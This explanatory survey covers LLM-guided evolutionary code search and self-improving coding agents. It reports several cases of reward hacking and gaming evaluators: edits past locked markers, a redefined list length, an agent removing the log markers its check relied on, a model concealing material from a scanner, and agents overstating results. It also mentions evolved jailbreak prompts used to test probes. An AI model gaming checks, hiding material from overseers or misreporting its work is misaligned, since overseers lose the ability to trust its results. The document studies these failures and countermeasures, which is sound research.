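*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as the source of variation and the evaluator as the fitness function. AlphaEvolve can tune part of its own search, because the model can suggest instructions for future prompts, and these evolve in a separate database. The user remains responsible for the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the models, the database and the component that builds prompts as parts of the commercial service, and treats the evaluator separately.

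OpenEvolve divides its programs among several populations, called islands, which occasionally exchange their best members. Each island groups programs by length and by how much their code differs from that of other programs, and keeps the highest-scoring one in each group. A program loses its place only to a higher-scoring one, so within a group the archive works like plus selection.

A random change to a line of code usually breaks it. A language model can read the program, see its score, and make consistent changes in several places, but not every edit is useful. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of 100 iterations each, from four systems including OpenEvolve. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but edits that added an external library, made the code more efficient or changed its structure were more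 likely to raise the score. About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. On mathematical tasks, a typical run's best program was only six edits away from the starting program, so most of the 100 iterations went into branches that did not produce it.

The ability to read code also changes how a search finds flaws in its evaluator. The creatures and controllers that exploited simulators found the errors by chance. A language model may have learned how evaluators usually work, and in some systems it can read the evaluator's code. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) presents one such system, Vesper, whose agents open files, run code and fix errors before they submit a program. Their starting files include both the algorithm and the evaluation code.

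### Exploits reported in 2026

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to reduce the memory that language models need. A model stores intermediate results for every token, or word fragment, of its prompt, and for long prompts these can take up more memory than the model itself. Each candidate program chose which tokens' results to keep, up to a fixed limit of k tokens. The evaluator then measured the model's performance on a benchmark of long texts.

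The programs arranged the tokens so that the k best came last, and then cut the list down to those k. In two runs, a mutation removed the code that made the cut. The resulting programs kept every token, so they scored 95.6, the same as with no compression. The evaluator did not check how many tokens a program returned. After the team restored the cut, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 in a test that discarded 88 per cent of the store, compared with 84.6 for the team's own best method.

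In a later run of 1,500 iterations, the selection step lay outside the markers that show which code may change. By iteration 1,073, the search had found a legitimate program that scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of the team's best method. At iteration 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 overtook it. In that program, an edit had removed the same piece of code from the supposedly locked section. The search did not keep the legitimate program. The markers did not prevent the edit because OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention them and the code that applied the edits did not check them.

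Both failures can happen without the model intending to cheat. Deleting a few characters is an ordinary programming slip, and the model used for the long run wrote its edits without reasoning first. Selection favoured the slip because the evaluator rewarded it.

Other exploits are harder to explain as slips. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One reported a program that had defined a new type of list and changed what its length meant. If an evaluator counts the points in a solution by taking the list's length, it can get a million when the list holds ten. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but this program changed the meaning of an operation that evaluators commonly rely on. Bäuerle and colleagues describe exploits as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments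 but give no count.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect misuse. The team also used it to find prompts that get past a model's safeguards, to test the probes on. In this second search, some prompts became so long that they crashed the servers, and they scored well because the evaluator counted a missing response as a success. The team changed the evaluator to count a missing response as a failure.

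The search for probes tested about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between the starting design and the best performance the team considered possible. The weighted error on test data fell from 3.53 to 2.53 per cent, a smaller improvement than the validation scores had suggested. A probe's score depends partly on its random starting weights, so the search also favoured designs that happened to get good weights. To reduce this effect, the team had the evaluator train each design several times.

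The fitness function also left out jailbreaks, which are prompts written to evade a model's safeguards, although the final test included them. The final evolved probe was better overall than the starting design, but it missed 11.3 per cent of a set of known jailbreaks, up from 2.4 per cent.

### How one inflated score spreads

When a search selects a program that scored well by luck, the program's offspring tend to fall back towards its true performance. But a program that scored well by exploiting a flaw in the scorer usually passes on both the exploit and its full score to its offspring.

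An exploit could spread quickly under the settings in Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments. Each run had five islands with at most five programs each. With a probability of 0.7, the next parent came from the top fifth of the scores, which on a full island is a single program. If that program were an exploit, it would supply about 70 per cent of the island's parents, and its high-scoring offspring would soon displace the legitimate programs. After every 50 new programs, each island copied its best to its neighbours in a ring, so an exploit could reach all five islands in two exchanges.

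Exploits can also spread through the prompt, a route that ordinary evolution lacks. OpenEvolve's prompts in these experiments included the three highest-scoring programs, so they could present exploits to the model as successful examples even if the parent program was legitimate.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from a task in which programs had to schedule 300 database transactions. One program scheduled only three, yet scored about five times as high as the best independently written programs. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached the exploit's score. The programs differed in their code, so a check for exact duplicates would not have revealed how uniform the population had become.

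### Countermeasures and their gaps

The earliest chance to prevent exploits is before the search begins. In the mathematicians' study, the AlphaEvolve interface let users test their evaluator on a small scale, and a critique agent compared the set-up with known patterns of exploitation. Participants found this useful, but exploits still emerged often during the runs. Bäuerle and colleagues did not measure how many exploits the critique prevented, and checking for known patterns offers little protection against new ones.

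Vesper adds an inspector to the search. After the evaluator scores a program, this second agent reads the code and bars the program from becoming a parent if it appears to exploit the evaluator. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. The inspector flagged 7.8 and 16.6 per cent of programs in two set-ups with GPT-5.2-Codex, and none written by the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Without the inspector, the stronger model's runs produced scores above 10 billion, although the best human packing scores 2.634. The weaker model's runs produced no impossible scores. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, but the evidence comes from two models, one task and two runs per set-up.

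The inspection did not improve the best valid result. In one set-up, the stronger model reached 2.63599 both with and without inspection. In the other, it reached 2.63110 with inspection and 2.63599 without. The weaker model did worse with inspection, which used tokens that could have been used to generate more programs. However, the researchers could identify the best valid result without an inspector only because they knew that any score above 3 had to be false. On an open problem, such a limit may be unknown. The flagged percentages also depend on the inspector's judgement, so they may include false alarms and omit exploits it missed.

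Another approach is to keep the evaluator out of the searcher's reach. *EVO-BENCH* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can improve the software that another, fixed model uses to perform tasks. The improving model could read the answers to 160 validation tasks to diagnose failures, but it could write only to that software and a separate workspace. The scoring code ran outside the improving model's sandbox, and each evaluation used a read-only copy of the software. The fixed model received neither the answers nor the scoring code.

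Even with the separation, some tasks required web searches, which could turn up the benchmark's answers. A scanner checked the retrieved material for known answer files, but one model, MiniMax M3, concealed material from it. The team discovered this in a later audit of the full records and scored the affected trials zero. The experiment had no runs without the separation, so it does not show how many exploits the separation prevented. Separation also cannot correct an evaluator that accepts the wrong output, as the list with a redefined length shows.

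Tests withheld from the search can detect programs that overfit the visible examples. Pelleriti and colleagues used private test cases to rescore programs written for programming contests, covering 30 combinations of run and problem. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems they were scored on. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points in the private test, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had improved.

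New test cases do not help if the same flawed evaluator scores them. The cache program that kept every token also scored 95.6 in the evaluator's second stage, which used separate data. The program would have passed any accuracy test, because the flaw was in what the evaluator did not check.

The remedy that has been measured best is to check directly whether a program has done the task. Oved and colleagues did this by rerunning the best programs from their experiments, or by using coverage data from the logs where it was available. The table below shows how many runs ended with a best program that failed these checks.

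| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Sending data between cloud regions | A plan that delivered nothing | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data between cloud regions | A plan that understated its own cost | 2 of 113 |
| Serving a language model | A server that answered 2 per cent of requests | 22 of 120 |
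| Circle packing | No invalid programs | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | No invalid programs | 0 of 120 |

The evaluators for the last two tasks validated every solution themselves. In transaction scheduling, the audit reduced evolution's largest apparent advantage over independent sampling from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. But each check catches only the failure it tests for. The plans that understated their cost passed the first check because they delivered all the data, and only a comparison with the real network revealed the understatement.

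Poudel and colleagues propose similar checks for OpenEvolve, including a change of about ten lines that would reject edits outside the marked sections. They have not measured its effect.

### Evolution and independent sampling at equal cost

Even a genuine high score does not prove that evolution was responsible for it. A language model can write thousands of programs independently from the task description, and the best of these may be just as good. Researchers usually test this by having both methods generate the same number of programs, but evolution uses more input tokens per program because its prompts include the parent and other earlier programs, and they grow longer during the run.

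In October 2026, Oved and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of tokens, the units in which providers charge for language models. They analysed 600 runs of 200 iterations each, using GPT-5-mini on five tasks, and compared them with 8,000 independent programs per task. An evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and an independent one took 4,000 to 6,000. With 23 million tokens, OpenEvolve would therefore produce about 1,000 programs, compared with 4,600 independent ones at 5,000 tokens each.

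The next table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best score from independent sampling, at equal token cost and after the audit. EvoX evolves its own rule for selecting parents, and AdaEvolve also adapts its search during the run.

| Task | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| Sending data between cloud regions | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
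| Circle packing | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Serving a language model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Evolution had a clear advantage only on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that this task allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program continues to help. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good.

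The result varies by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern on the two mathematical tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested on the other three tasks, evolution's advantage averaged 30 per cent and exceeded 50 per cent on the data-transfer task. The comparison ended at about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' total budget, when the independent programs ran out. Evolution was still improving at that point and sampling had nearly stopped, so evolution's advantage could be larger over a longer run.

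Small percentage improvements can matter, too. AlphaEvolve's circle packing set a record by beating the best human result by less than 0.1 per cent. Whether evolution or sampling found a construction makes little difference to mathematicians who want a better one, provided it is valid, but it is essential to any claim that a particular search procedure works better.

This applies especially to procedures that tune themselves. With GPT-5-mini, the two adaptive methods were at most six percentage points ahead of OpenEvolve on any task, and AdaEvolve was behind on the Heilbronn problem. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, their largest lead was ten points. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of programs would have overstated AdaEvolve's performance, because each of its programs used about 1.5 times as many tokens as OpenEvolve's with GPT-5-mini.

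Much of a result can also come from the starting program. In the cache study, the run that produced the team's best method began with a program that already scored about 91.2, and 25 iterations of evolution added only about 0.2. Poudel and colleagues attribute most of the progress to earlier rounds, in which they examined why the search had stalled and redesigned the part of the program that the search could change.

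## AI agents that rewrite their own improvement procedure

In AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, a better circle packing doesn't help the system write its next program. An improvement can help with the next one if the evolving program is the agent that writes the edits. Such an agent consists of a language model and the code around it, often called a harness, which contains the model's instructions, its tools and the procedure for using them. The systems in this section rewrite the harness but don't change the model's weights.

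### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before every rewrite. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests each new version of an agent on programming tasks. The first agent had only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing a file or overwriting all of it.

1. Draw a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Have a second language model read the parent's record on a task it failed and propose one general improvement.
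3. Let the parent make this change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents get another 140 on the main benchmark.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n),

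where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30 per cent and has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen. The weight never falls to zero.

The agents cannot edit the model's weights, the benchmark, the archive or the formula for choosing parents. The prompt for the second model, which decides what to improve, is also fixed. The design assumes that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself, since its own harness is a program.

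After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in Python software projects, up from 20.0 per cent. Among other changes, the agents had learned to view selected lines, replace exact strings, and make several attempts at a task before choosing the best. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The next table compares the system with three reduced versions, using the smaller sets of tasks from the search.

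| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made every edit, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, almost two thirds of the full gain, so most of the improvement did not require the agents to get better at editing agents. The archive mattered more. The best agent descended from two agents that scored below their parents, and a search that always builds on the current best would probably have abandoned them.

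One full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The evolved harnesses also worked with other models, but unevenly. The harness evolved on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on that benchmark from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. The harness evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised the scores of two Claude models on Polyglot by only about one point.

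### An agent that disabled its own check

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to correct a fault. When the context became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text, such as a claim that all the tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect this, the harness added markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating the log. Each agent attempted three programming tasks, and its final score was its average across them. On each task, it could earn up to 1 point for avoiding imitation and, once it did so, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model.

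In a run of 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2.0 without cheating. Its ancestors had tried measures such as deleting claims of tool use when no tool had run. Another agent scored 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. It had removed the markers that the check looked for from the log, despite an instruction not to change them, and recorded tool use in a different format, so the check could no longer detect invented results.

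The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues found, without giving counts, that such exploits were more frequent when the code was visible. Even when hidden, the check relied on log entries that the agents' own code produced. Eurisko's H59 used the same kind of access to edit the records that determined its Worth.

The main experiment also had a possible leak, because the model that proposed improvements could read the benchmark's private tests and could have suggested building the answers into the harness. The researchers inspected the logs and modifications and found no sign of this. Hard-coded SWE-bench answers would also not explain why the agent evolved on that benchmark solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2 per cent for the first agent.

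### Judging an agent by its descendants

The formula for choosing parents favours agents with high scores, but a high score doesn't guarantee good descendants. In Avida, the programs that reproduced best in the short run had mutation rates too low for long-term progress. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes an agent's own success rate as a poor predictor of what its descendants achieve.

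The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues at the Saudi university KAUST introduced in 2025, therefore judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Its measure is

CMP = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade).

Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 15 of 60, while agent B solves 9 of 20 and its descendants solve 33 of 60. A scores higher on its own, but its clade succeeds on 34 per cent of tasks, compared with 53 per cent for B's. The search is therefore more likely to build on B.

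To choose a parent, the system draws a random success rate for each agent's clade from the range that fits the clade's results, then picks the agent whose clade got the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is explored further. The system decides separately which agent to test next, based on each agent's own results. Strong descendants therefore get more tests and count for more in the clade's average, which partly offsets the effect of weak ones.

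According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the search can only estimate the value from existing descendants. A new agent has no descendants, so its clade's success rate is its own. The measure lets selection take longer-term results into account, but early choices still depend on immediate scores.

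A comparison in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the benefit is mainly speed. Each system had three runs of about 800 task evaluations. On the tasks that guided the search, the Huxley machine reached 88.3 per cent in 16 hours, and the Darwin machine reached 86.7 per cent in 43 hours, though these times also depend on how each system ran its tests. In single runs with another language model, the Darwin machine scored slightly higher.

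### Hyperagents and an editable improver

Getting better at programming may help an agent improve its own code in a way that getting better at reviewing papers probably won't. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, first published in March 2026) therefore makes the improvement procedure itself editable. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts: a task agent that does the task, and a meta agent that edits the whole program, including itself. The meta agent can read earlier agents and their results, and it decides what to change. In the Darwin machine, a fixed prompt determined the changes.

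In the main experiments, the language models, tasks, evaluation procedure and formula for choosing parents stayed fixed. The researchers let the system modify parent selection only in a preliminary experiment. They also withheld the final test tasks from the agents.

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin machine had. A more demanding experiment combined two other tasks, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median test scores from five runs per method.

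| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any search | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The score for judging papers rose from 0.0 to 0.710, but the agent's judgment improved less than this rise suggests. The first agent scored zero because it did not answer in the required format, and random guesses in that format would score about 0.5. Hyperagents did not perform significantly differently from the Darwin machine with hand-adapted prompts. An editable improver could therefore replace human adaptation to each task, but the experiment doesn't show that it works better than human adaptation.

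The researchers then tested whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements in general. They froze the meta agents and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent could create up to 50 new task agents.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in the grading score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
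| Both | 0.630 |

The gains carried over, and nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. The hand-adapted Darwin agents gained nothing on the same test. During the earlier runs, the hyperagents had added tools for tracking performance and a memory for lessons from previous attempts. According to one note, a version was accepting 94 per cent of papers because the previous correction had gone too far.

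The advantage nearly disappeared in a longer test. When the meta agents could keep modifying themselves for 200 iterations, runs that started with the evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved hyperagents gave the search a head start, but there is no clear evidence that they improved its final result. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not claim to have established self-accelerating improvement.

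### Evaluators that change with the agents

Some tasks are hard to score with a fixed evaluator. For example, no test suite can determine whether a research paper is good. A language model can act as the reviewer, but a search may learn to exploit its biases. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, first published in June 2026, evolves the evaluators along with the agents they score. Its name refers to a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do too.

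The search consists of periods called epochs.

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the agents that depend on it.
2. Meanwhile, new evaluators evolve, and the system tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator replaces the frozen one only if it does better on these examples.
4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and begins the next epoch.

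The known answers are a fixed standard for judging the evaluators. For paper reviewers, they are real decisions to accept or reject a paper. For proof graders, they are human marks for solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The agents can edit the evaluators' code but not these answers or the code that compares evaluators with them.

To guard against luck, the comparison uses a cautious estimate, the 5th percentile of a probability distribution for each evaluator's accuracy:

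5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F),

where S is the number of correct judgments and F is the number of errors. An evaluator with 8 correct judgments out of 10 gets about 0.53, while one with 70 out of 100 gets about 0.62. The second one wins because there is more evidence for its accuracy.

Deleting the old scores is essential. When the researchers kept them, the rankings of agents before and after they replaced the evaluator had a correlation of at least 0.90, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search.

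Unlike the changing weights in stepwise adaptation, a new paper reviewer can change which candidates count as best. Human decisions on existing conference submissions limit how far reviewers can drift, but the agents being scored write new papers, which those decisions don't cover. In the baseline system, which used the Huxley machine's search with fixed evaluators, the reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones.

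Iacob and colleagues responded by also rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessor had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates. It agreed with 80 per cent of the human decisions, less often than the baseline reviewer did. The extra reward makes sense only if those AI-written papers deserved rejection, and no human had reviewed them. Equal acceptance rates don't show that a reviewer is unbiased unless the two groups of papers are equally good.

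The most convincing results come from programming, where tests can check the answer. The system evolved a code reviewer alongside the programming agent and used both tests and reviews as scores. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, its best agent solved 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for the baseline. On Polyglot the lead was smaller, 71.7 per cent against 69.9 per cent, but the search used fewer tokens.

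A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the research papers by the system's best writer and 21.8 per cent of those by the baseline writer. All four preferred the system's writer, but their acceptance rates for the baseline writer's papers ranged from 1 to 64 per cent.

The system's best proof writer earned an average of 4.33 points out of 7 from a panel of three AI graders, compared with 3.73 for the baseline and 4.07 for a human-designed prover. The standard errors were about 0.4. One of the three graders had evolved in the same system as the proof writer. Without that grader's scores, the proof writer averaged 4.03, the baseline 3.60 and the human-designed prover 4.08, so the proof writer no longer led.

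### Searching without task scores

Two other systems remove task scores from the search. ELITE, which Ren and colleagues introduced in November 2026, relies on a language model's judgement of the code. In each generation, the model proposes seven improvements to the current agent and implements each in a separate copy. It then reads all the working copies and combines compatible changes into one successor. Fixed checks test whether the successor compiles and can still call its tools, and if it fails, the search keeps the parent.

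The following table compares the methods when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the edits and did the tasks. The Darwin and Huxley machines used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches, while ELITE received no scores. The figures for the evolved agents are averages of three runs.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
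| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE without the fixed checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

The two searches with scores gained more than 26 points on the tasks they had used for selection and almost nothing on the others. This suggests overfitting, though that can't be the whole explanation, because ELITE also gained much more on SWE-bench Pro than elsewhere without using any results from that benchmark. The first agent may have had weaknesses that mattered more there.

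The fixed checks prevented a collapse, but they cannot detect when an agent gets worse without breaking. In one run, performance rose from 60.0 to 86.7 per cent over five accepted updates but fell twice along the way, and the search could not detect either drop. Ren and colleagues also tested a version that scored the seven copies and kept the best. In a single run, it reached 91.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro but did worse than ELITE on the other two benchmarks.

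In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, September 2026), each agent reads records of earlier edits, including failed actions and their results, and uses them to revise its own code. Two lineages run for ten generations and share their records. One looks for missing abilities, and the other tries to improve how the agent changes course when a plan fails. The agent cannot change the code that runs the model, records its actions and limits its budget.

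Average success across the two final agents rose in all six combinations of model and benchmark. The largest individual gain was 11.2 percentage points, on a benchmark of command-line tasks. However, one agent lost 1.6 points on another benchmark. With DeepSeek models, the search cost $4.03, about half as much as two alternatives that used scores, and its results were competitive.

The evidence for the method's central idea is weaker. In one test, the researchers withheld the editing records, and in another they had the first agent make every edit. Each change lowered average success by only 2 to 3 percentage points on 120 tasks, and each figure comes from a single search.

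A written goal keeps SelfSearch on its objective, as does the overlap between editing an agent and other programming work. The researchers refined the goal during pilot searches by reading the agents' actions and code changes. The goal for the GPT models was an agent with "greater ability to improve agents, including itself", while the DeepSeek version put general task-solving ability first.

The GPT agents followed their goal closely. In generations 8 to 10, both lineages worked mainly on better ways to read the records of their own edits. Neither final agent used the resulting record reader on any of the 269 benchmark tasks, though other tools, such as text search, were useful on those tasks. Without an outside score, an agent cannot gain by gaming a benchmark, but its effort can drift toward improving itself. Nothing in the search measures whether this still helps with anything else.

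### A test of inventing a training method

These systems change how a model works on a task, but not how it learns. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published in October by the research group Epoch AI, reports early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether AI agents can change how models learn. The agents try to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The human-invented technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes.

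The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models, which already knew about the technique, did better but did not fully match it.

InnovationEval has covered only one technique so far, and the comparison is demanding because the researchers chose a published success. The test doesn't measure how often human researchers with the same budget would find something as good. The search behind DiscoRL found a better learning rule by adjusting the numbers in a neural network, whereas agents in InnovationEval have to come up with an idea, test it and recognize whether it works.

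The agents also did the last of these steps poorly, overstating their results in their reports. This would be a serious weakness in a system that improves itself by reading its own notes. A hyperagent's memory, for example, contains its conclusions about which changes worked, and a false entry could mislead every later version that relies on it.
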